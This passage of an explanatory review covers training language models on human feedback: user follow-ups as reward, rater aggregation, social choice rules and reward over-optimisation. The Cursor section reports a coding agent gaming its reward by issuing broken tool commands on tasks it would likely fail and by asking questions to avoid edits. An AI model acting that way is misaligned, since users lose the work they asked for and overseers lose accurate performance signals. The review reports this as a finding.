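In the example about whether water is wet, the user asked for YES or NO and objected when the chatbot wrote "YES, water is wet". Suppose the model gave YES a probability of 50% without the objection and 55% with it. The credit for YES is ln(0.55/0.50), or about 0.1, so training hardly changes that word. Suppose the comma after YES had a probability of 60% without the objection and 3% with it. Its credit is ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3, so training teaches the model to stop after YES when someone asks for a one-word answer.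 These probabilities are invented, but the researchers use the same calculation. A plain thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct word.

The researchers also prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses their messages, the total credit for an answer equals the user's unstated score for it minus a normalising term. Real users don't fit these assumptions neatly, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

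They trained several small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. The main set came from Shi, Wang and colleagues' *WildFeedback*, which keeps roughly the 3% of a larger collection, WildChat, where users visibly reacted to the answers. The researchers then repeated the training with conversations drawn at random from WildChat. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

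| Test | Before training | After training on selected conversations | After training on random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

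The gains are small but consistent on the selected conversations, and most of them shrink without the selection. A model half the size improved much more on general requests, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got worse at maths and coding. When the team trained this smaller model only to imitate the chatbots' answers in the data, its score on general requests fell to 18.9. Since imitating the answers made the model worse, the improvement must have come from the users' reactions.

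The method works fairly well even when a follow-up isn't feedback. When a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second message barely changes the probability of any word in the email, so the credits stay close to zero. Nobody therefore has to sort complaints from new requests first. But the method learns from malicious complaints as readily as from honest ones, so the researchers say it needs extra safeguards.

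The same technique can fit a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But the same language model simulated the user and judged the results. Real people are less consistent, so satisfying them would probably take longer.

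### Does the user's complaint really help?

Liu and colleagues are doubtful. They collected requests where a user had complained about a chatbot's answer, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers to each. GPT-4o-mini wrote one after seeing only the original request, and the other after also seeing the chatbot's answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two new answers. It preferred the one written with the complaint's help only 48% of the time when it could see the complaint itself, and 19% of the time when it saw only the original request.

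They also trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on these new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each run. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer, more detailed requests from real users. The scores below are for training on WildChat conversations, and higher is better.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
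|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Comparing the last two rows shows that giving the complaint to the model that wrote the training answers helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna did worse than with no training at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state exactly what they want in WildBench requests. A model trained on answers that satisfy wishes missing from the original request may learn to guess at unstated wishes and follow the stated ones less closely.

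Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The second message improves the recipe for that person. But if the developer trains the model to answer the first message with a vegan recipe, the model will also give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta.

That example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, in which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are useful and that the usual ways of scoring answers hide this. They first removed complaints that reflected one user's taste, which left about 48%. They then had two models revise 1,000 real answers with and without the complaint, and a third model checked whether each revision fixed the problem. The large model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it. The small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 26% without it and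 53% with it.

The team then asked the third model simply which revision was better. In some cases, only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, so the third model should always have chosen it. It did so only 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's. If this is right, tests like those of Liu and colleagues would undervalue feedback even when it works.

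The results on real conversations are weaker evidence than they look. The check measured whether the revision did what the complaint demanded, which favors a model that has read the complaint. When a person repeated the check on 63 cases, agreement with the model was poor (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance). The judge that picked the better revision saw the conversation but not the complaint. If the request was ambiguous, the judge may have had good reason to prefer the other version, just as raters who see only "Shorten this report" may approve a version without figures. Removing matters of taste should reduce this problem, but a model did the removing, and a human reviewer marked 86% of its decisions as correct.

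A second experiment avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers took good answers to hard technical questions and planted an error in each, for example by reversing a comparison in a piece of code. They then wrote simulated complaints that varied in detail and measured how often each model removed the error. Here the automatic check agreed well with people (kappa = 0.81).

| What the model saw | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
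|---|---|---|
| No complaint, just a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A complaint that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A complaint that said what the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| A complaint that said how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This is the clearest available measurement of the two parts of a reissued command. Roughly a third of the benefit came from learning only that the answer was wrong, and the rest came from the details. The two middle rows are less certain because they rest on 400 cases each. The less capable model gained more from every kind of complaint. Unlike real complaints, though, simulated ones are always correct.

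The planted errors are also stronger evidence against the judge, because taste can't explain preferring a revision that still contains the error. For the large model, when only the revision written with the complaint had removed the error, the judge still preferred the other one 39% of the time and called a tie another 6% of the time. The researchers found that models tended to misjudge the same problems they had failed to fix unaided. Revisions made without a complaint also contained more changes of style, which the judge seemed to like.

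Both sides are probably right about different things. A complaint usually helps a model repair the answer it refers to. That doesn't mean training on all complaints improves the model's first answers, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training. Their criticism of model judges also can't fully explain the earlier study's results, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and scores rose on one and fell on the other. Model judges may make more mistakes on harder questions, but nobody has rescored those answers to check. The earlier study also relied on an automatic detector to find complaints, so some of the "complaints" in its training data were probably ordinary messages.

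Some complaints apply to everyone and others to one person, and a developer can try to separate them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each follow-up into parts and compare each part with the set of answers that would fully satisfy the original request. If every answer in that set already has the property the user mentions, the part is a fix, such as a corrected fact, and the model should learn it as default behaviour. If only some of those answers have it, the part is a refinement, such as a request to explain something through a kitchen analogy. The model learns nothing from parts that are unrelated, contradictory or unclear.

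The system uses a version of self-distillation to train one add-on to the model with the fixes. It trains a second add-on with the refinements to check whether any of them applies to a finished answer. The team reports strong results on two benchmarks. The method depends on the model sorting the parts correctly. For example, the model would have to determine whether a shortened sales report must include the sales figures, which the manager's first command didn't specify.

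### Voice assistants and coding agents

Amazon was learning from rephrased commands on a large scale before modern chatbots existed. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe a system that did this for the voice assistant Alexa. When Alexa transcribed a request as "play maj and dragons", it found no such artist. Some customers gave up, but others repeated the request more carefully and got the band Imagine Dragons. The system learned to replace the failed request with the successful one, so that later customers got their music straight away.

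The team took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session counted as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off at the end, for instance by saying "stop", or left after Alexa had failed to carry out the request. Every other session counted as a success. For each request, the system then looked at what customers said afterwards and gave each possible replacement a score:

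score = how often customers who start with the request reach the replacement × how often the replacement succeeds

The system chose the replacement with the highest score, if that score beat the original request's success rate. Suppose 10% of customers succeed with "play maj and dragons", 40% then say "play imagine dragons", and that second request works 90% of the time. The replacement scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is more than 0.10, so Alexa uses it. The system updated its replacements daily and blocked any that performed worse than the original request.

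In live trials, the replacements cut the rate of failed requests by more than 30%, with 11.8 wins for every loss. Voice commands suit this approach because huge numbers of people make the same few requests, so their mistakes can cancel out. But the definition of success is loose, since a customer who got the wrong song and put up with it would have counted as satisfied.

Fixing an error could also remove the evidence that the fix was needed. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alexa, which often misrecognized requests for Lorde's song "Team" as "play theme". Once the system began replacing "play theme" with the correct request, customers stopped complaining. The logs then showed "play theme" as a request that worked, so the next update dropped the replacement. The errors returned, customers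 began to rephrase again, and the system relearned the replacement.

Always treating the replacement as part of the customer's own sequence of requests would prevent this cycle but cause a different error. If the system wrongly turned "play la da dee" into "play lady", customers would object, and the logs would make a good request look faulty. The team instead judged each replacement separately, by comparing outcomes for customers whose request Alexa had replaced with outcomes for those whose request it had left alone. The system also gave a replacement less weight if customers then made a similar-sounding request, since they had probably not got what they wanted. The new version reduced failures by up to 31% relative to the old one and adapted faster when customers' preferences changed.

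Cursor, which makes programming tools, now retrains a much more capable system in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company's coding agent, Composer, learns from how programmers react to its work. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it against standard tests. In a live comparison, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. The gains are modest, and the company hasn't separated the effect of follow-ups from that of its other signals.

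The agent also learned to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent had issued an invalid command to one of its software tools. The agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts weren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Later the agent began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This was harder to spot, because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous command. The agent would have made fewer and fewer edits if nobody had stepped in. Cursor's own monitoring caught the problem, and its engineers had to change the reward, although Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder because they notice when their work isn't getting done.

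## What changes when more people rate?

A developer can expand the group of raters in two ways. She can collect more verdicts on the same shortened report, which reduces random error. She can also recruit different kinds of people, such as marketing staff alongside accountants, which changes whose approval the predictor estimates. Developers often do both at once, so a verdict that contradicts an earlier one may be a correction or come from someone with different needs.

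### More verdicts on the same result

Combining several people's votes on one result works the same way as combining verdicts on many similar results. If raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general theorem in 1785. It also shows that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each is right less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right only 38% of the time.

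| Raters | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 45% of the time | Variance of the average error, independent raters | Variance of the average error, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 78% | 43% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 84% | 41% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 90% | 38% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 98% | 31% | 0.04 | 0.23 |

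The last two columns are for raters who give scores, and they show what happens when raters tend to make the same mistakes. Most raters do, to some extent, because they read the same instructions and like the same tidy page. (Raters who see the machine's verdict first may share its mistakes too.) Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and let s² be the variance of one rater's error, a measure of its typical size. For n raters,

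variance of the average = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With r = 0.2, the variance never falls below 0.2 s², the same variance that five independent raters would give. Going from nine raters to 900 would reduce the variance less than going from three to five.

Recruiting people who make different mistakes lowers r. If r fell from 0.2 to 0.1, a very large panel would be worth ten independent raters instead of five. So a more varied panel can improve accuracy even when a question has one right answer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make a similar point informally in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, arguing that a varied group is less likely to miss something important. In the office example, one accountant who checks the numbers may help more than a dozen extra people who don't.

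Larger panels also raise a predictor's test score without improving the predictor. The predictor in the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time but scores 66% against single raters, would score about 77% against majorities of five and 82% against majorities of nine. A developer who enlarges the test panel between rounds could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in the predictor.

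Researchers often train on one kind of verdict, individual or majority, and test on the other. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four ratings of each pair of answers, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained predictors on one of the four ratings, chosen at random, because developers typically collect only one, and tested them against the majority. This design is sensible, but its scores can't be compared with those of a team that tests against single ratings.

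### Giving better raters more weight

A plain majority counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each result as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with these guesses to estimate how often that rater approves bad results and rejects good ones.
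3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose the method finds that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The more accurate rater rejects a report and the other two approve it. If good and bad reports are equally common, her verdict alone makes rejection 9 times as likely to be right as approval (0.9/0.1). Each approval divides those odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so the two together divide them by 2.25. That leaves odds of 4 to 1 for rejection, so the method rejects the report with 80% confidence, whereas a simple majority vote would have approved it.

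Estimates like these can also save money. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes collecting labels for an image until confidence in the answer passes a threshold, with a cap so that a few images that never reach it don't use up the budget. If raters are right 70% of the time and the threshold is 80%, the developer stops as soon as one verdict is two votes ahead, because a lead of one vote gives 70% confidence and a lead of two gives 84%. Without a cap, this takes 3.4 votes on average. A fixed panel of five costs almost 50% more and is no more accurate.

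The second step is weak because the method can't check ratings against the truth, so it counts raters as reliable if they tend to agree with the others. If nine raters approve tidy pages and one accountant keeps rejecting them for miscopied numbers, the method will rate the accountant as unreliable and reduce her weight. It can do the same to someone with unusual but legitimate tastes.

### When each person has a slightly wrong rule

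The majority-vote calculation treats each verdict as having an independent chance of error, but people's mistakes usually have a pattern. For example, one rater may always ignore length, while another may always insist on a chart. *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2019) therefore assumes that there is one correct rule and that each person consistently applies a noisy version of it. The paper examines when a learner can recover the correct rule from everyone's answers. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework for working out how many examples a learner needs.

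The main condition is that people's rules must, on average, disagree with the correct rule on a smaller share of cases than with any other candidate. Given enough people, the candidate that contradicts the fewest answers is then very likely to be the correct rule. The number of answers needed grows with 1/(gap)², where the gap is the difference between the average share of disagreement with the correct rule and with its closest competitor. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so going from a thousand candidates to a million roughly doubles the number of answers needed.

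One answer per person is enough if there are enough people, but extra answers can't make up for having too few people. Zhang and Conitzer study a case where judges pass or fail exams, and each judge has an answer key with some entries replaced by coin flips. If the share of replaced entries is η, the number of judges needed is proportional to 1/(1 − η)², so replacing half the entries quadruples the number needed. They prove that this requirement remains even if the learner knows every judge's whole answer key. Asking the same ten raters more questions shows more clearly what those ten believe, including their mistakes, so at some point the developer needs new people.

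The way the learner combines verdicts also matters. In a toy example, three people give nine verdicts in total. The rule that contradicts the fewest of them depends on a single feature. If the learner instead takes the majority verdict on each distinct case before looking for a rule, four rules fit equally well.

Adding raters doesn't help if everyone's rule is wrong in the same direction, because the average person's rule is then closer to a wrong candidate than to the right one. Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether a correct rule exists for moral questions, and suggest that such a rule may be "a useful fiction".

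### More raters per result, or more results?

Suppose a developer has a budget of 900 verdicts to find out which of two predictors is better. She could have 900 reports judged once each or 300 reports judged three times each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, for yes-or-no questions and a large enough budget, she should have 900 reports judged once. Many teams would choose 300 reports instead because three verdicts per report give cleaner labels.

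If the predictors are right 80% and 75% of the time and each rater 70% of the time, the expected difference in their scores is 2 points with single verdicts and 2.8 points, or 1.42 times as large, with majorities of three. But with a third as many reports, chance moves the scores about 1.73 times as much (the square root of 3), so the developer is more likely to pick the wrong predictor. Three votes can never increase the expected difference by more than a factor of 1.5, however noisy the raters are. The proof covers large budgets, and a computer search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller ones.

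Repeated votes help most when raters' errors are independent. If raters always get some reports right and always get others wrong, a majority vote adds nothing. Repeated votes can still be the better choice when each report takes a lot of resources to produce, which might be true of an agent that runs for hours on each task. They can also help in the unusual case where raters' mistakes favour the worse predictor.

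For training, the bound from Natarajan and colleagues gives the same ranking. Its main error term shrinks as (1 − 2e) times the square root of the number of labels grows. At a 30% error rate, merging single votes into majorities of five raises 1 − 2e from 0.4 to 0.67, but it leaves a fifth as many labels, which divides the square root by 2.2, so the error term is larger overall. Experimental results are more mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite one experiment that favoured single labels for fine-tuning language models with realistic errors, and an older one that favoured repeated labels for decision trees when the labels were very noisy. A developer who already has several verdicts per result may do better to train on them separately than to merge them, although merging is safer if the model's assumptions are badly wrong.

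Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how much each extra person's label helps to predict another's. They used three collections of dialogue in which three people had labelled the emotion in each turn. They hid one person's label and had a model predict it, first with none of the other labels, then with one, then with both. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, seeing one label reduced the prediction penalty (the negative logarithm used earlier) by 0.583, and seeing the second reduced it by another 0.221. The first made the hidden label about 79% more probable in the model's forecast, and the second another 25%. Across the three collections, the second reduction was between 32% and 38% of the first. Two labels therefore reduce the total penalty more if they are on different turns than if they are on the same one (by 1.17 against 0.80 for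 IEMOCAP).

These findings agree when the goal is to find the most common verdict. Measuring the spread of opinion takes more than one vote per result, because a single vote can't show whether raters disagree. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between a model that answered just as people did and a slightly worse one. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that reliably told the two apart, with the most reliable number of raters per item in brackets.

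| Dataset used for the simulation | Comparing majority verdicts | Comparing the full spread of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments on social media | 2,500 ratings (1 per item) | 1,000 ratings (120 per item) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings (1 per item) | 500 ratings (80 per item) |
| Offensive text, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings (2 per item) | 1,000 ratings (140 per item) |

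*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that teams often need more than ten. That is good advice for anyone who cares about the range of opinion. The most extreme settings are harder to believe, because a thousand ratings at 140 per item cover only seven comments, which can't include many kinds of insult. The simulation also treats every item as a draw from one simple distribution, and the team hasn't checked its advice by collecting new data.

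It also treats each rating as independent, although a strict rater is strict about everything. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings in a way that kept each rater's habits. For the toxic comments, which the same people had judged in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to compare majority verdicts rose from 500 to 2,500. The correlation problem applies across items too, so five people judging 20 comments each provide less information than 100 people judging one each.

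The newer simulation only partly supports the advice about majority verdicts. One rater per item was still best for the toxic comments, but 40 were best for the chatbot conversations. The chatbot finding conflicts with the 2025 result, perhaps because the team now resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from a fitted formula. Neither simulation refutes Dorner and Hardt's theorem, because the simulated models give several answers to each item, unlike the models they study.

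Labeling more results helps only if the labels are good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set hardly improved a reward model, while 290,000 curated comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Fewer than 20 trained people supplied the human labels, over about nine months. The most reasonable plan for a developer is probably to collect one careful verdict on each of many varied results for training, and to have ten or more people rate each result in a smaller test set to show where people disagree.

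### What averaging does to a minority

Everything so far assumes that there is a right answer. Now suppose that 60 of 100 raters work in finance and want the figures, while 40 work in marketing and want the story behind them. Neither group is mistaken. If the developer trains on majority verdicts, every label favours the figures and the data don't record what the other 40 people want.

Keeping the individual verdicts preserves the split in the predictor, but not necessarily in the policy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference becomes a score gap of about 0.4 in favour of the figures. A policy trained only to get the highest score will then keep the figures every time, as it would if all 100 raters had agreed. So marketing gets nothing in either case. (As Zhang, Wang and colleagues found, standard predictors often fail to preserve even the split.)

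Averaging scores can favour the minority instead. Suppose finance staff mildly prefer the figures, 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, and marketing staff strongly prefer the story, 5 to 1. The version with figures averages 2.8 and the story averages 3.8, so the story wins although most people prefer the figures. That may be fair, since marketing staff care more. But averaging also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4. The median, the middle score, stays at 6 whatever she reports, but it ignores how strongly she feels.

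A developer can avoid some of this by predicting each person's approval separately. They can train a classifier for each rater and combine the outputs by vote, which *Perspectives in Play* (2025) uses as a baseline, or give a single predictor information about the person whose approval it should estimate. They can also predict the spread, such as "60% will approve". The office assistant could then give each department its own version, or ask which one the user wants. But when one output has to serve everybody, such as a report sent to all the company's staff, somebody still has to decide how to combine the predictions.

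### Why the rule for combining votes should be public

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, has been working on this problem since the 1950s. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers already make such decisions without saying so, and they show how much can depend on them. Suppose 23 raters rank three versions of a report:

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
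|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the version with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the versions two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first. These three respectable rules give three different winners from the same 23 people's rankings.

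A cleverer rule would not remove the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options either copies one person's ranking or lacks at least one of a few attractive properties. One of those properties is that the group's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.

Ordinary RLHF lacks that property, though nobody chose to give it up. Conitzer and colleagues cite research showing that some standard methods amount to a Borda count, in which an answer's score depends on which other answers are in the comparison. With two versions on offer, the figures win among the 60 finance and 40 marketing raters. Suppose a second version of the story is added, and everyone thinks it is slightly worse than the first. With two points for first place and one for second, the figures get 120 points, all from finance. The better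 story gets 80 from marketing and 60 from finance, so it wins with 140, even though nobody's opinion of the original two versions has changed. Language models often produce several nearly identical answers, so this could plausibly happen by accident in real preference data.

Conitzer and colleagues propose two ways to add an explicit step to training that combines people's ratings. In the first, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a published rule merges the rankings, and the predictor learns from the merged ranking. In the second, a model learns to predict individual ratings from facts about the rater. The developer then simulates the ratings of a representative sample of the people the system will affect, and combines them by a stated rule. The second version needs fewer real raters, but it relies on the model's predictions of what people with certain characteristics think, and some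 of those predictions could be badly wrong. Conitzer and colleagues are arguing for a research programme, and they test neither version.

With an open rule, developers would also have to defend how they treat different raters. Dawid and Skene's method gives some people more weight than others. Most people would accept giving the accountant's verdict more weight when the question is whether a number was miscopied. But when raters are choosing between figures and story, the same method would give less weight to whichever department is smaller.

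### An early attempt to write for everyone

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind tried to get a language model to write statements that a divided group could accept. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain and put them in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" A model with 70 billion parameters generated 16 possible consensus statements from the group's opinions. A reward model then used each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each statement. The software combined these predictions to pick one statement, which the participants rated on a seven-point scale. The team collected ratings and retrained twice before the final tests.

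To combine the predictions, the team used a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(1/n) × Σ u^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is each person's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much the least satisfied people count. At α = 0 the formula gives the average. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest individual score. Suppose four people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all rate another 5. The first statement ranks higher by average, 5.75 to 5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 5 to 2.

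In the main tests, the team used the average. More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the chosen statements to those from models that had only been given instructions or a few examples. The advantage over the same trained model without the selection step was much smaller, but statistically significant. Group members started on different sides of about half the questions. In 41% of those cases, the system produced at least one statement that everyone agreed with at least mildly. People also preferred the best statement 65% of the time over the best opinion written by another member of their group, but this comparison favors the system because the opinion writers were arguing for their own views, not trying to please the group.

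A further check showed that the statements depended on who was in the group. For some statements, the researchers secretly left out one or two people's opinions. Those people agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did, but rated its quality about the same. If people had agreed with the statements only because they were well written, both groups would have agreed equally. For anyone choosing raters, this is direct evidence that people whose opinions are left out tend to like the result less.

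Statements chosen for the highest average and those chosen for the highest minimum showed no detectable difference in ratings, either on average or from the least satisfied member. This seems to be only weak evidence against the argument that the rule matters a lot, because the setting made agreement unusually easy. All 16 candidates were attempts at compromise based on the same opinions, so both rules probably led to similar choices. The groups were also small, everyone lived in Britain, and the team had removed questions likely to attract extremist views. The choice of rule has more effect when a report must either keep the figures or drop them.

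### Does a broader pool make predictions more accurate?

There is little direct evidence about the effect of adding raters. The 2025 and 2026 studies of broad pools mostly measure how many ratings a reliable test needs. No published experiment appears to have widened the pool while keeping the number of ratings fixed, then checked the predictor's accuracy for each group. The Skywork result shows that a small team can produce labels that do very well on standard benchmarks, but not whether people unlike that team would approve of the same answers.

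Accuracy is also an awkward measure here because a broader pool of raters changes what the predictor has to match. Suppose a predictor trained on accountants' verdicts matches accountants 85% of the time and marketing staff 55% of the time. If the developer adds marketing staff until they make up half of the test panel, the score falls from 85% to 70%, although the predictor hasn't changed. If retraining on both groups then brings it to 78% for accountants and 74% for marketing staff, the overall score rises to 76%, which hides the drop from 85% to 78% for accountants. Giving the predictor each rater's department as an input might avoid this trade-off.

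Cost is the usual objection to broad pools. *Who and What?* (2026) notes that a panel that reflects a whole population needs many raters for each item, which few research teams can afford. Small random panels can easily miss small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of five has a 77% chance of including none of its members, and a panel of 20 still has a 36% chance. The paper suggests analysing existing datasets to find where raters' backgrounds and the content of an item interact, and spending the money on those items.

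Training data may not need full panels. If 10,000 people from a broad pool each judge one report, about 500 of the verdicts will come from that 5% group, and a predictor can combine them as it would any other noisy labels. The developer has to record who gave each verdict, because otherwise the minority's consistent verdicts are very hard to distinguish from mistakes.

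## What does each round of retraining add, and when does it stop helping?

Each round adds people's verdicts on the policy's current outputs, which the old predictor could only estimate from verdicts on earlier ones. Suppose the raters in the first round mostly saw reports in plain paragraphs, plus a few with two or three headings, and preferred the ones with headings. The predictor learns to score headings highly. The policy, trained against this predictor, adds more of them until its "shortened report" is a page of headings with almost no text. The predictor still scores this page highly because no rater has judged one like it. Once raters have rejected a few hundred of these pages, a retrained predictor can distinguish useful headings from useless ones. More verdicts on the old reports wouldn't have helped much, because none of them looked like this.

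### How far can a policy train before it gets worse?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Its scores counted as real approval, so the team could check real approval at any point without paying raters. They trained smaller predictors on its verdicts and then trained policies against those predictors. Real approval rose at first and then fell, while predicted approval went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted this formula:

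real approval gained = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. α reflects how useful the predictor is early on, and β reflects how quickly its mistakes outweigh that benefit. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, real approval peaks when d is about 4.5 and returns to its starting level when d is about 12. Larger predictors and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the predictors did little better than chance.

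Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If a predictor's errors are well-behaved and unrelated to quality, real approval still rises with predicted approval, only more slowly. When the errors vary as much as real quality does, each extra point of predicted approval brings half a point of real approval. For real approval to fall, either the errors must have an unusual distribution or the policy must have learned to produce a kind of result that the predictor overrates, such as the page of headings.

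One precaution is to penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked about as well as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

### What fresh verdicts correct

Meta's work on its social chatbot shows how quickly a predictor goes out of date. Each time a new batch of comparisons came in, Nie and colleagues retrained their predictor on the new batch and all earlier ones. They then tested every version on every batch. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each version picked the rater's choice.

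| Predictor trained on verdicts up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the September predictor had lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing by October. Retraining restored that advantage each time. Adding new verdicts didn't worsen predictions for older batches but hardly improved them either, which suggests that what the predictor learned from each batch applied mostly to that batch. Some of the recovery may have occurred because comparisons within a batch were similar, and the users' conversations were changing along with the chatbot.

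The twelfth version won 70.7% of the predictor's comparisons but lost usage in its live trial. There were warning signs before the trial. On conversations from internal testers, the new version won only 43.7% of the predictor's comparisons, and it had begun to use far more emojis. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation and aims for about 60%, because a very high score is most likely to come from responses unlike those in the predictor's training data.

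The conversations used for training also need to be fresh. The team trained the same model once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the fresh conversations raised Meta's measure of how much active users chatted by 10.6% more than training on the older ones, though that measure tracks engagement, not approval.

### One loop, step by step

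*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how little expert feedback such a loop needs. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for AI safety research proposals. In place of a human expert, a stronger model wrote a critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. This was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The predictor was based on the same small model that wrote the stories or plans.

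The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's marks, using on the order of 100,000 samples. The stories improved by 39 points and the plans by 18, and the researchers took these gains as the available improvement. They then tried to get as much of it as possible with fewer marks. One version of their method changes only the predictor's prompt. For the stories, it works like this:

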